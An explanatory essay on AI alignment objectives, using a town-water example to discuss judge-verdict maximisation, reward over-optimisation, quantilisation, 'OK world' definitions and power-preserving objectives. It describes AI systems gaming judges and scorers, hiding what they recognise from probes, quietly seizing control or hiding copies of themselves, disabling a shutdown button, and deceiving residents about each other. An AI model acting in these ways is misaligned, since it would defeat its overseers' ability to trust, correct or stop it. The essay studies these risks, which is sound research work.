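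These experiments are encouraging, but still some way from the diamond example. The questions came from exams and quizzes, where the true answer is also the one a well-informed person would give. A direction in the network that tracks what the model represents as true, like the translator, would therefore score as well as one that tracks what the model predicts an expert would believe, like the simulator. To tell them apart, researchers would need questions on which experts are wrong and the model is right, and some other way of knowing the answers.

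Dingeto also warns that a model trained to disguise what it recognises can defeat the method. This is a problem for the suggestion that developers use internal readings as feedback, because training would reward the guard both for being honest and for any change to its activations that made it look honest.

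## How a strong search finds the judge's mistakes

Suppose the designers have dealt with influence and false evidence. The judge is the resident as she was in January, and she gets a true description of every plan. Repair won under those conditions with a score of 0.8. But the AI had found only three plans, and a longer search might find a fourth.

In one plan, *Fountain*, the AI shuts off the pipes and rebuilds the town's routine around a single fountain of very pure water, where each household collects its supply at fixed times of the day and night. Neighbours meet there, musicians play, bills fall and nobody digs up a street. The resident reads the full description, including the timetable, and gives it 0.95. Living there would be miserable, because everything from cooking to washing a sick child would have to fit the timetable. If she had understood what that would be like, she would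 have given it 0.2.

The AI picks Fountain without telling her anything false or changing her. It has chosen correctly by its own standard, since its goal is her verdict. The designers wanted her verdict only as a guide to how good the plan is, and here her verdict is wrong.

### Why the highest score is suspect

Some alignment researchers consider this a fatal flaw in any AI built to maximise a verdict. Their argument has three premises:

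1. Every judge overrates some plans.
2. The number of possible plans is vast, so some of them are plans that the judge overrates enormously.
3. An AI that maximises the verdict picks the plan with the highest one, whether the plan deserves it or the judge has made a mistake.

An adversarial input is one designed to make a system go wrong. If the premises hold, the AI is searching for adversarial inputs to its own judge, even though nobody asked it to. A hypothetical judge has the same problem, because with so many plans, the description of one might confuse even the wisest person.

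An invented example shows how the length of the search matters. Of 1,000,000 possible plans, 10 resemble Fountain, so the judge scores them at 0.95, but they are worth only 0.2. Another 9,990 are good plans, which she correctly scores at 0.8. She also correctly scores the rest at 0.4. The AI looks at a random sample of the plans and carries out the one with the highest score.

| Plans the AI looks at | Chance that it picks an overrated plan | Average verdict | Average true value |
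|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| 100,000 | 65% | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 0.95 | 0.20 |

A search of 1,000 plans will almost certainly find a good one. Searching further mostly adds chances of finding a Fountain, so the verdict keeps rising while the town gets worse off. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise it.

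### Which mistakes matter

People clearly do overrate some things, but the argument works only if some of those mistakes are large. If a judge's score is never off by more than e, the plan the AI picks is worth at most 2e less than the best one available. With e at 0.05, the town could lose no more than 0.1. One speaker in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue about training AI on human feedback, calls Goodhart's law a problem of generalisation and not of approximation, because the danger comes from a judge who is wildly wrong about some plans rather than slightly wrong about all of them.

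Such a judge can look excellent in tests. In the million-plan example, her average error is 0.0000075, and a check of 1,000 random plans would have a 99 per cent chance of finding none of her mistakes.

Where the errors fall matters just as much. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a judge who adds the same constant to every score still ranks everything correctly, so no amount of searching can exploit that error. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the result depends on the judge's accuracy among the best answers rather than overall.

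*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example. A system produces two answers 49 per cent of the time each and a third answer 2 per cent of the time. Their true values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The scoring rule partly rewards an irrelevant feature that the rare answer has a lot of, so it scores the answers 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Tests on typical output would show the rule ranking the two common answers correctly, but a system that maximised the score would always give the rare answer, which is the worst.

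The dialogue also offers some evidence that people can make large errors. The same speaker recalls research on happiness which found that people greatly underestimate how much a long commute will affect them, and overestimate how much a crippling injury will in the long run. Fountain exploits much the same weakness, since it gives everyone a commute to fetch water. These are everyday errors, though, and don't show that people would approve of a catastrophe.

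A judge can avoid large errors if she has very little to judge. She could work out one plan in detail, score it 1 and score everything else 0. The AI would then have no errors to exploit, but she would have had to find the plan herself.

Ten options at each of twenty steps already make 10^20 plans, so the premise about the number of plans is easy to accept. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites a recent model by Marklund and colleagues in which an agent that optimises over a large space of outcomes is very likely to perform catastrophically.

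Even if no real system looks at 10^20 plans, comparing only two or three, as people do, helps only if those plans come from a safe source. If training has rewarded a system for suggesting plans that the judge liked, a great deal of searching has already gone into its first suggestion. The AI also has to predict her verdicts, so its search can find mistakes in the prediction as well as in her judgement.

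The premise about maximising is a choice by the designers. An AI whose goal was good water, and which used the verdict only as evidence, could discount scores that seemed too high. In the example, every plan with a score of 0.95 is overrated, so an AI that knew this would skip them all. This remedy depends on knowing where the judge goes wrong. An AI whose goal is the verdict has no use for the remedy, because it correctly predicts that the judge will give Fountain 0.95.

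The designers could instead try to make the judge cleverer as the AI improves. Checking a plan is usually easier than inventing one, but this advantage shrinks if the inventor knows how the checker works. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) considers AI helpers that oversee a more powerful main system. A helper is most at risk when the main system is optimising the helper's output directly, and safer when the main system's goal has little to do with that output. By this standard, making the judge's verdict the AI's goal puts her most at risk.

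### Measurements of over-optimisation

Researchers can study this problem with reward models, networks trained on people's comparisons of answers to predict which answers people will prefer. An AI that predicts its judge's verdicts would rely on a similar model.

Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used one reward model, the "gold" model, as a stand-in for people, because repeatedly asking people whether the answers were really improving would be expensive. They trained other reward models, the proxies, on the gold model's judgements, and then optimised a language model against a proxy. They did this either by reinforcement learning or by generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score, as the AI does in the million-plan table.

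To measure how far optimisation had moved a model from its original behaviour, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if nothing has changed. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed this formula, where d is the square root of the KL divergence:

**R(d) = d(α − β log d)**

The constants α and β depend on the size of the proxy and on how much data it learned from. The score rises until log d = α/β − 1 and then falls. Larger language models gained less from the optimisation but over-optimised by about the same amount. Penalising a model for moving away from its original behaviour didn't improve the gold score at any given distance.

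Some later methods train directly on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard.

Recent work shows the same pattern. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) studied models trained on scores from rubrics, which are checklists of what a good answer should contain. On medical questions unlike those in training, the gold score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the proxy score kept rising to 72 per cent. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

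In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained to answer legal questions seems to have skipped the stage of real improvement. Its accuracy fell from 50 to 33 per cent between steps 15 and 45 of 476, while its reward rose. On a separate set of 320 questions, the trained model got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

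*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* reviews work showing that performance under optimisation can decline, improve steadily, or fall and then recover, depending on how the proxy's errors relate to what optimisation favours. Changing only a model's instructions can also raise a score without improving the work it is meant to measure. In one case the paper describes, an automatic search over prompts raised the agreement between a model's explanations and the reference explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but the model had copied the references' wording and was no more precise at identifying defects.

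More feedback helps, but slowly. Aouad and colleagues found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

**√min(log M, K)**

where M is the number of comparisons that the proxy learned from and K is the KL divergence that the designers allow. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation can't be expected to help and may do harm. Increasing the comparisons from 1,000 to 1,000,000 doubles log M, which raises the ceiling by only about 41 per cent. The law fitted their experiments very well, but those also used a gold model in place of people. The accompanying proof treats the values of different answers as independent random draws, which real plans are not.

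Cleverer judges have also been disappointing. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared AI judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that answer straight away, in creative writing. Training usually reached a better peak result against the judges that answered straight away. A judge's skill at assessing a fixed set of answers is therefore a poor guide to how well it stays reliable when a model is optimised against it. Designers can also keep retraining the judge on new human feedback, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that this only slows over-optimisation and brings smaller gains each time.

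In these experiments, training or a search pushed the models towards the judge's mistakes. AI agents can also investigate a judge themselves. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in a test had acted largely to learn how the test's scorer worked.

### An AI that doesn't aim at the verdict

The researchers who make the argument from adversarial inputs would respond by no longer building AI systems whose goal is a high evaluation, not by improving the judge. They illustrate their alternative with an example of two imaginary children.

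A mother wants her son to work hard at school. She could raise him to care about working hard, or to care about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work. At first, both versions of the boy would behave alike. But as the boy who cares about her judgement gets cleverer, he notices that she has a crush on the gym teacher and gives slightly higher marks to any plan that involves being near the teacher. Eventually he finds some absurd performance that she would rate far above the top of her usual scale. The boy who cares about working hard could find it too, but he has no reason to look, because it wouldn't get any work done.

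An AI that values clean water would still evaluate plans. It might think of five ways to clean the water and choose the one that seemed best. But it wouldn't search for whatever made its own evaluation as high as possible, and it would try not to fool itself, because a mistake would leave the water dirty. Its values might not need to be perfect either, just as someone who loves pink diamonds and someone who loves white ones would both make diamonds. Its designers would reward it during training for actually cleaning water, hoping that it comes to value clean water and not the reward.

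Critics reply that this moves the problem into training. If the trainers mistake a photograph of a diamond for a real one and reward it, the AI may learn to value photographs of diamonds and use all its intelligence to pursue them. Similarly, a boy who was meant to value hard work might learn to value difficulty, and sign up for harder and harder courses while his marks collapsed. Neither the AI nor the boy would think they were exploiting anyone's mistake, but the person who wanted diamonds or good marks would be no better off.

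The critics add that a judge only has to be good enough that the AI can't find a mistake worth exploiting, and that she could examine the AI's reasoning as well as its finished plans. An AI with its own values would also face hard cases. For example, if it could make diamonds more cheaply by letting in some impurities, it would have to decide how impure a diamond can be.

An AI that values clean water has no incentive to look for flaws in its own standard, which is an advantage over one that maximises a judge's verdict. But its designers would need to teach it the right value using feedback from the same fallible people, and nobody has shown that this is easier than building a judge who is hard to fool. They would also give up the original attraction of using a person's judgement, which is that the AI's goal would still refer to someone whose verdict could count against it if training went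 slightly wrong.

### A random draw from the top

Designers could instead keep the verdict but have the AI optimise it less hard. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduced quantilisation, a method by Jessica Taylor, a research fellow there. The AI starts with a distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely she is to take each one. It ranks them by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

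In the million-plan example, the top 1 per cent consists of the 10 overrated plans that resemble Fountain and the 9,990 good ones. A random draw from these 10,000 plans has a 0.1 per cent chance of picking an overrated one, whereas a maximiser always picks one. The average true value of the draw is 0.7994, compared with 0.2 for the maximiser's pick.

The guarantee holds because drawing from the top fraction q makes any action at most 1/q times as likely as it was in the starting distribution. The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times what it would be if the AI drew from the starting distribution itself. With q at 1 per cent, the factor is 100. Overrated plans reach that limit exactly here, rising from 0.001 per cent of the million to 0.1 per cent of the top 10,000. The KL divergence from the starting distribution is at most log(1/q), which is about 4.6.

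Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the guarantee in terms of true value. Suppose the score can overrate a plan but never underrate it, and overrates plans by at most k on average in the starting distribution. Then:

**average true value ≥ average score − k/q**

In the example, k is 0.0000075. With q at 0.01, the average score is 0.80015 and k/q is 0.00075, so the guarantee is again 0.7994. Shrinking q until only the ten highest-scoring plans remain raises the average score to 0.95, but k/q grows to 0.75 and the guarantee drops to 0.2.

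If the score never underrates a plan, no other strategy offers a better guarantee than quantilization. If plans can be much better than they look but only slightly worse, either maximising or imitating the starting distribution offers a better guarantee. If the errors are unlimited in both directions, only imitation offers any guarantee. *When to use quantilization* describes limits on the benefits or harms of an AI's actions as unrealistic in general, and leaves open whether any important task meets the conditions.

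The method also rarely picks the best plans. Even if the ten plans at 0.95 were excellent, the AI would pick one of them only 0.1 per cent of the time, because it can't tell an excellent plan from an overrated one. If the ten are overrated, there is a 63 per cent chance that the AI will pick at least one of them in 1,000 independent draws. That may be tolerable if the worst result is an inconvenient fountain, but not if one of the ten plans would kill everyone.

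Carey tested the method on three games in which the score was deliberately a poor guide to the intended behaviour. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forwards but earned its score by leaning forwards. Ordinary maximisers exploited the score in all three games, and the quantilisers did better. But a system that imitated the human demonstrations did somewhat better than the quantilisers in two of the games, including the only one to which the guarantee applied. The quantiliser clearly beat imitation only in the hopping game, and only when it copied the top 1 per cent of demonstrations.

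How well a quantiliser works depends on its starting distribution. An AI that looks for a good enough plan might build a powerful maximiser to find one, whereas a quantiliser that starts from what people might do is unlikely to do that if people hardly ever would. But if no person could solve the problem, that distribution may not contain a solution. Designers could get more ambitious plans by starting from an AI trained to please the judge, but that training would already have favoured plans she mistakenly rates highly. If 5,000 of the AI's million plans resembled Fountain, rather than 10, a draw from the top 1 per cent would pick such a plan half the time.

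## Defining "the world is OK"

An AI that looks for the highest score will also find the judge's mistakes, so designers might give it a less demanding goal. The judge could say whether the world in a given future is OK, instead of scoring that future from 0 to 1. The AI's job would be to bring about a world that the judge calls OK.

People seem to agree more about disasters than about ideals. The residents of the town with unsafe water might argue for years over what a perfect town is, but hardly any of them would accept cholera. This is a common impression that hasn't been measured, and it has exceptions. Flooding a valley for a reservoir is a disaster for the farmers there but an improvement for the people who will drink the water. Still, a modest goal leaves less to specify, because nobody has to describe the ideal to the AI in advance.

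### Five definitions

A definition of "OK" is only as good as the worst world that satisfies it, because an optimiser may find that world.

Suppose we define the world as OK if the judge says it is. Fountain passes easily, since a resident who mistakenly gives a plan 0.95 would presumably also call it OK. If the judge lives in the resulting world, the AI could cut off the water of any household that complains. Fear would then make her say the world is OK, although her values haven't changed and she knows exactly what is going on.

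Designers could instead measure things such as bacteria in the water and the number of people in hospital, and require each measurement to stay within a limit. The AI could meet the limits, with every reading accurate, by moving everyone who falls ill to another town. Measuring the whole country would prevent this, but limits on totals and averages still let a few people suffer badly. If 99 per cent of 10,000 residents must have safe water, the AI can leave out the 100 who are most expensive to supply.

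The designers could define "the world is OK" as everyone being alive, healthy, free and informed. These conditions apply to each person separately, so the AI could meet them by giving each person a comfortable house in a valley of her own, with good medical care, accurate news and no locked doors, even if she never saw her family again. The designers could add company to the list, but they would have to keep guessing what else they had left out.

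Another definition avoids the list by requiring that nobody be worse off than if the AI had done nothing. If a flood would have drowned 300 residents, this definition would allow the AI to prevent the flood and then poison them, because they would have died anyway. It would also forbid Repair if the roadworks made one person late for work.

Finally, the world might count as OK if people can still change course. This is attractive because no mistake would have to be permanent. But a starving town with an honest election next month can change course, and it is not OK now. People may also be able to change course but never do it. For example, an AI could convince residents that voting it out would be madness, even though they are free to do so every year.

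Requiring all five conditions together would probably rule out all these bad worlds. For instance, a judge who heard a true description of the lonely valleys would say no, and the poisoned residents are not alive. But the combined test would also rule out Repair, because of the roadworks. Designers who relaxed the test to allow Repair would have to decide how much harm to allow, and to whom, which is most of what they hoped to avoid by asking for an OK world.

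### A day, a decade or longer

A world can be OK at the judged time and collapse the next day. Suppose the judged time is 31 December 2039, and the AI is considering three plans. *Late repair* leaves the water unsafe for years and cleans it just before that day. *Borrowed water* supplies clean water throughout the 2030s from an underground source that runs dry on 1 January 2040. *Lasting repair* also supplies clean water throughout, and leaves behind sound pipes and people who know how to maintain them.

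| Plan | OK on the last day | OK every day of the decade | OK every day, and people can keep it that way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late repair | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Borrowed water | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Lasting repair | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Judging a whole period is much better than judging one day, but it makes a single bad day count as failure. If ordinary life had a 0.2 per cent chance each year of a day that wasn't OK, a century would have only an 82 per cent chance of passing. An AI that could prevent all such days by controlling everything would raise its chance of passing by 18 percentage points. Designers could allow a few bad days, but they would then need to specify how many and how bad.

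By asking what remains possible afterwards, we can identify the problem in Borrowed water without judging the whole future. But the designers have to say for whom it must be possible. If only the AI can run the pumps, the water will stay clean after 2039 only while the AI cooperates. Requiring people to manage without any machines would go too far, since no modern city could. A reasonable compromise might be to require that people be able to keep the water clean with this particular AI switched off.

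### Why a yes-or-no goal can still be ambitious

A yes-or-no test may sound as though it gives the AI a point at which to stop. But if a yes is worth 1 and a no is worth 0, the expected utility of a plan is just the probability of a yes:

**EU(plan) = P(the judge says yes, given the plan)**

Suppose an AI can repair the pipes and leave the residents alone, with a 0.98 chance of a yes. The remaining 0.02 covers droughts, accidents and the possibility that a future council neglects the pumps. If the AI also takes control of the council and the power station, the chance rises to 0.999. It therefore takes control, even though the gain is only 0.019, because nothing in the objective counts against doing so.

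Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, retells a similar example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. An AI has to prove a mathematical conjecture, and it will either succeed or fail. It turns the whole planet into computers because this makes a proof more likely.

If the AI expects the judge to say no to a takeover, it will avoid a coup, because that plan has a low chance of a yes. But an AI can also take control in small amounts. It could hide a spare copy of itself, buy up the land around the reservoir, or make itself a little harder to switch off. The judge might call a world with any one of these OK, and each slightly raises the chance of a yes. Because the AI is never completely certain of success, there is always some small chance of failure left to reduce.

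It is disputable how far this argument predicts the behaviour of real systems. Power is often called a convergent instrumental goal, meaning something that helps with almost any final goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in this idea, but proves that no such goal can rank all the options an agent might face, so in many situations the idea predicts nothing. The paper argues that it predicts more when agents have a chance of absolute or near-absolute power, as does an AI that can get from 0.98 to 0.999 by taking over a town.

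Designers could tell the AI to stop looking once it finds a plan with at least a 0.95 chance of a yes. The quiet repair and the takeover both meet that threshold, so the AI has no reason to prefer either, and the result depends on which it finds first. On a harder problem, a quiet repair might have only a 0.90 chance of a yes, and the AI would have to keep searching until it found something more drastic.

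Adding an upper limit, so that the chance must lie between 0.95 and 0.99, doesn't help much. The AI could still take over the town and leave one pump faulty to keep the chance below 0.99. Quantilisation would do better, because it picks at random from what people might do to mend the pipes, and that would rarely involve taking over the town.

Designers could also subtract a penalty from the AI's score for its effects on the world. If the penalty were 0.01 for the quiet repair and 0.05 for the takeover, their scores would be 0.97 and 0.949, and the AI would choose the repair. The designers would need a way to measure those effects.

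### Borderline cases

A town without water for one minute a day is OK, and a town without water for 23 hours a day is not. Nobody can name the minute at which it stops being OK, but a yes-or-no test needs a cutoff. If the designers set it at six hours and every extra hour of supply costs money, the AI has a reason to cut the water off for exactly six hours, which makes borderline outcomes the most likely ones.

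Christiano and colleagues expect borderline cases to matter less than this suggests. If things are going well, it will be obvious that people are alive and healthy, and once that becomes ambiguous, something has already gone wrong. Designers could therefore count every doubtful case as not OK. The AI would have to keep the water on long enough that nobody could reasonably complain. The line between clear and doubtful cases is also vague, but a mistake about it does less harm, because a case just on the wrong side is still nearly OK.

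This caution would sometimes block good things. A woman with dementia might want a machine that restored her memory, even if it left unclear how far her thoughts were her own. Doing nothing can also lead to a doubtful world. If every available plan leads to one, the rule excludes them all and gives no way to choose the least bad.

Christiano and colleagues suggest settling some hard cases by asking where a thing came from. If an AI builds a strawberry from scratch, people may be unable to say whether the result counts as a strawberry. There is much less doubt if it grew on a plant descended from one that existed before the AI did anything unusual.

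The same approach could work for people who look well on camera. They might be the town's residents living as they always have, or they might be actors, machines built to look human, or residents with tiny computers controlling some of their neurons. The AI could distinguish the ordinary history from the others without a definition of health. But the approach depends on the AI answering honestly, and it can't show that the ordinary history was good, since people fall ill and go hungry in ordinary ways.

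### Whose line counts

The residents will disagree about what counts as OK, so somebody has to decide between them. Giving everyone a veto protects minorities but may block most acceptable plans. If 50 people each independently reject 2 per cent of acceptable plans, only 36 per cent of those plans will pass. Under simple majority rule, 51 residents of 100 could decide that a world in which the other 49 go thirsty is OK. Carroll and colleagues propose giving a veto to every possible version of one person, which could also block too many plans. The problem would be greater in a town, which has many people with many possible versions each.

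People outside the group have no say at all. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) studied this in small grid simulations where an AI assistant helps one user while a bystander shares the space. The assistant could unknowingly leave the bystander unable to reach the states she wanted. How often this happened varied greatly with the assistant's objective, even in the same layout, and a more capable assistant didn't always do more harm. Simulated bystanders can't complain or go to court, so the rates are a poor guide to real towns. But the result suggests a better objective could protect outsiders without making the AI less capable.

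### Ordinary life as the test

Designers could leave most of these questions open and require only that people remain fit to answer them later. An AI might not know which changes would slowly damage people's judgement, so Christiano and colleagues suggest that it should, where possible, keep people in the conditions they are adapted to. If change is unavoidable, it should prefer the new conditions that most resemble the old ones. It could also shield people from some changes, or agree with other AI systems to make changes slowly. The standard is the conditions in which people's judgement developed, rather than what would happen without the AI, because that could include the paperclip advertisement.

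But ordinary life includes poverty and disease, so an AI that preserved it forever would not be doing well. The town could also carry on as before while somebody else bought all the land and water around it. By the time the residents decided what they wanted, they would no longer be able to get it. This is why Christiano and colleagues also want the AI to gather resources. A complete definition would need some measure of what people, or the AI acting for them, can still achieve.

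### Attainable utility preservation

Turner developed a measure of this kind for the AI's own abilities. His method, attainable utility preservation, gives an agent a main task and a set of side goals. The agent loses reward if an action changes how well it could pursue the side goals:

**R_AUP = R − λ × (sum of |Q_i(action) − Q_i(nothing)|) ÷ (sum of Q_i(nothing))**

R is the reward for the main task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Q_i is the total reward the agent could still earn by pursuing side goal i, either after taking the action or after doing nothing for one step. Later rewards count for less in this total.

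For example, suppose three side goals are worth 10, 6 and 4 if the agent does nothing. Pushing a crate into a corner, where it will be stuck for good, reduces the first to 5. The penalty is 5 ÷ 20 × λ, or about 0.17 with the value of 0.67 that Turner used. Walking round the crate costs only a short delay, so the agent does that. (The values of the side goals are invented.)

The side goals don't have to resemble anything people want. Turner generated them at random, and five were enough in the crate test. A stuck crate gets in the way of many goals, so a penalty based on a few arbitrary ones can also protect the one that matters.

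The result depends on what the agent compares its action with. If it compares the present with the starting state, it has a reason to stop changes that have nothing to do with it, even the moving hands of a clock. If it compares the present with a world in which it never acted, it may rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, collect the reward, and put the vase back so that it breaks as it would have done anyway. Turner's preferred version compares acting now with doing nothing now. He tried several versions in five small grid worlds:

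| Version of the agent | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| No penalty | It trapped the crate, bumped into a person and disabled its off-switch |
| Compares with the starting state | It disabled its off-switch and blocked a pallet on its way to a person |
| Compares with never having acted | It rescued the vase and then let it break |
| Penalises only lost abilities | It disabled its off-switch |
| Compares with doing nothing now, and penalises gains and losses | Nothing |

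The method penalises gains in ability because an agent that avoids being switched off becomes able to pursue every side goal. The successful version also had a perfect model of its world and looked several steps ahead. A version that learned by trial and error and compared only immediate effects failed the off-switch test. In a larger environment based on the Game of Life, a simulation of patterns on a grid, the method earned 98 per cent of an ordinary agent's reward with just over half the side effects.

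These experiments are old, but they showed clearly how much a rule against making things worse depends on its baseline. The method would probably also discourage the town's repairs, because they change what the AI can do in many ways. It could miss what happens to people, since it measures only the AI's abilities. For example, locking the residents out of the pumping station would hardly change what an AI with the key could do.

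### When the judge decides later

Turner also asked what an agent should do if it will learn its real goal only later. In a delayed-specification game, a person knows the true reward function but reveals it at some random later time. Until then, the agent knows only how likely each possible reward function is. Turner proves that the agent's best strategy balances the reward it can expect now, averaged over the possible goals, against its ability to pursue whichever goal the person eventually reveals.

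If the judge hasn't made up her mind, this suggests defining a world as OK if the AI could still bring about whatever she turns out to want. An AI that followed this definition wouldn't drain the reservoir today, because she might want a reservoir.

If the agent has the same chance p of learning the goal at each step, the weight on keeping its abilities is p ÷ (1 − p), against a weight of 1 on present reward. The two weights are equal when p is 0.5, and the weight on its abilities falls to about 0.01 when p is 0.01. Turner reads the formula as making the agent more cautious when it expects a later correction, but the weight on its abilities shrinks as p shrinks. A judge who takes decades to decide would therefore get less protection than one who decides next week.

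Turner used the game to test his penalty in two of the grid worlds, revealing the goal at step 10. With 1,000 random goals, the penalised agent did better than an ordinary agent 78 per cent of the time in the crate world, but only 49 per cent in the world with a walking person. He didn't know why the results differed. The penalised agent did far better in both worlds when the true goal was to finish the task without the side effect, and only slightly worse when the true goal was the exact opposite, so it had kept the ability to pursue either goal.

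Turner warns that an agent that maximises its own abilities may be dangerous, because it may prevent people from correcting it. An AI could prepare for anything the judge might want by taking control of everything she might want it to use.

### Measuring people's power instead

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes an objective based on what people can achieve. The AI considers a wide range of goals that each person could have, without trying to learn what she actually wants. It uses a model of human behaviour to estimate how well she would attain each goal if she pursued it.

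For each possible goal g, C_g is the probability that she would attain it, reduced if attaining it takes a long time. Her power, measured in bits, is:

**I = log₂ (sum over goals of C_g²)**

Someone who can reliably choose between two goals has 1 bit, and someone who can reliably choose among eight has 3. Squaring the probability of achieving each goal favours reliable choices. Ignoring delays, four goals with a 50% chance each add up to 4 × 0.5² = 1, which gives 0 bits.

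The AI then combines everyone's power:

**P = −log₂ (sum over people of 2^(−ξI))**

The number ξ controls how much the formula favours people with little power. With ξ at 1, two people with 3 bits each give a P of 2. If one has 6 bits and the other has none, P is about −0.02, although the total is still 6 bits. With ξ at 10, even unlimited power for 1,023 people who each had a choice between two goals could not make up for taking away one other person's last such choice. Similar formulas combine power over time and across uncertain outcomes, so periods of powerlessness and the risk of them count heavily.

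This objective removes one of the main reasons to manipulate a judge. Persuading the resident that unsafe water is fine doesn't raise her score, because the AI already counts both her ability to get clean water and her ability to get anything else she might want.

Designers could use the measure to limit an AI that has some other task, such as by requiring that people's long-term power never falls below its starting level. That would be a fairly precise version of "the world is OK", although Heitzig and Potham warn that the AI might find no plan that meets the requirement. They concentrate on an AI that maximises the measure softly, choosing actions at random but favouring those that give people more power, which reduces the danger that it will exploit flaws in the measure. They think this objective might be safer than one based on rewards, and reached a similarly cautious conclusion earlier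 in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025).

The simple models suggest some good behaviour. The AI would avoid offering people more options than they could handle. It would make binding promises, because people can plan better if they know what it will do. It would sometimes ask for confirmation, since a person may give an order by mistake. In one example, where people make a mistake 10 per cent of the time, it acts after one order and one confirmation.

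The AI would usually let people pause it, unless they would do so too often or depended on it too heavily. But in most versions of the model, it would disable a button that destroyed it, because people would lose its help permanently. Residents who decided that the AI itself was the problem would then be unable to get rid of it.

The AI might also deceive people about each other. Suppose residents would all save water if they believed their neighbours were doing so, and this would leave everyone with more options. The AI could then gain by falsely telling each resident that the others had already started. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the AI for leaving people with false beliefs about how others behave. They also expect that the AI might accidentally gain more power than the people it helps, for instance by making discoveries that only it can understand.

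Another weakness of the measure is that it treats all goals alike. If the list of goals includes every colour of water bottle, a resident who can choose among 1,024 colours has 10 bits of power, even if she has no running water. Designers could leave the colours out, but they would then be deciding which choices matter. The AI also needs an accurate model of what people can do. Heitzig and Potham worry that training could produce convenient but false models, and call for independent experts to try to break the whole approach. They proved some of the predicted behaviour in small models and offer the rest as hypotheses. Tests with real people are still to come.

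They also expect problems with population and with who counts as human. In their formula, each extra person adds a positive amount to the sum, which lowers P however powerful that person is. If a third person with 3 bits joins the two who have 3 bits each, P drops from 2 to about 1.4. An AI that added newborns to its list would therefore have a reason to discourage births. If it kept its original list instead, it would take no account of anyone born later.
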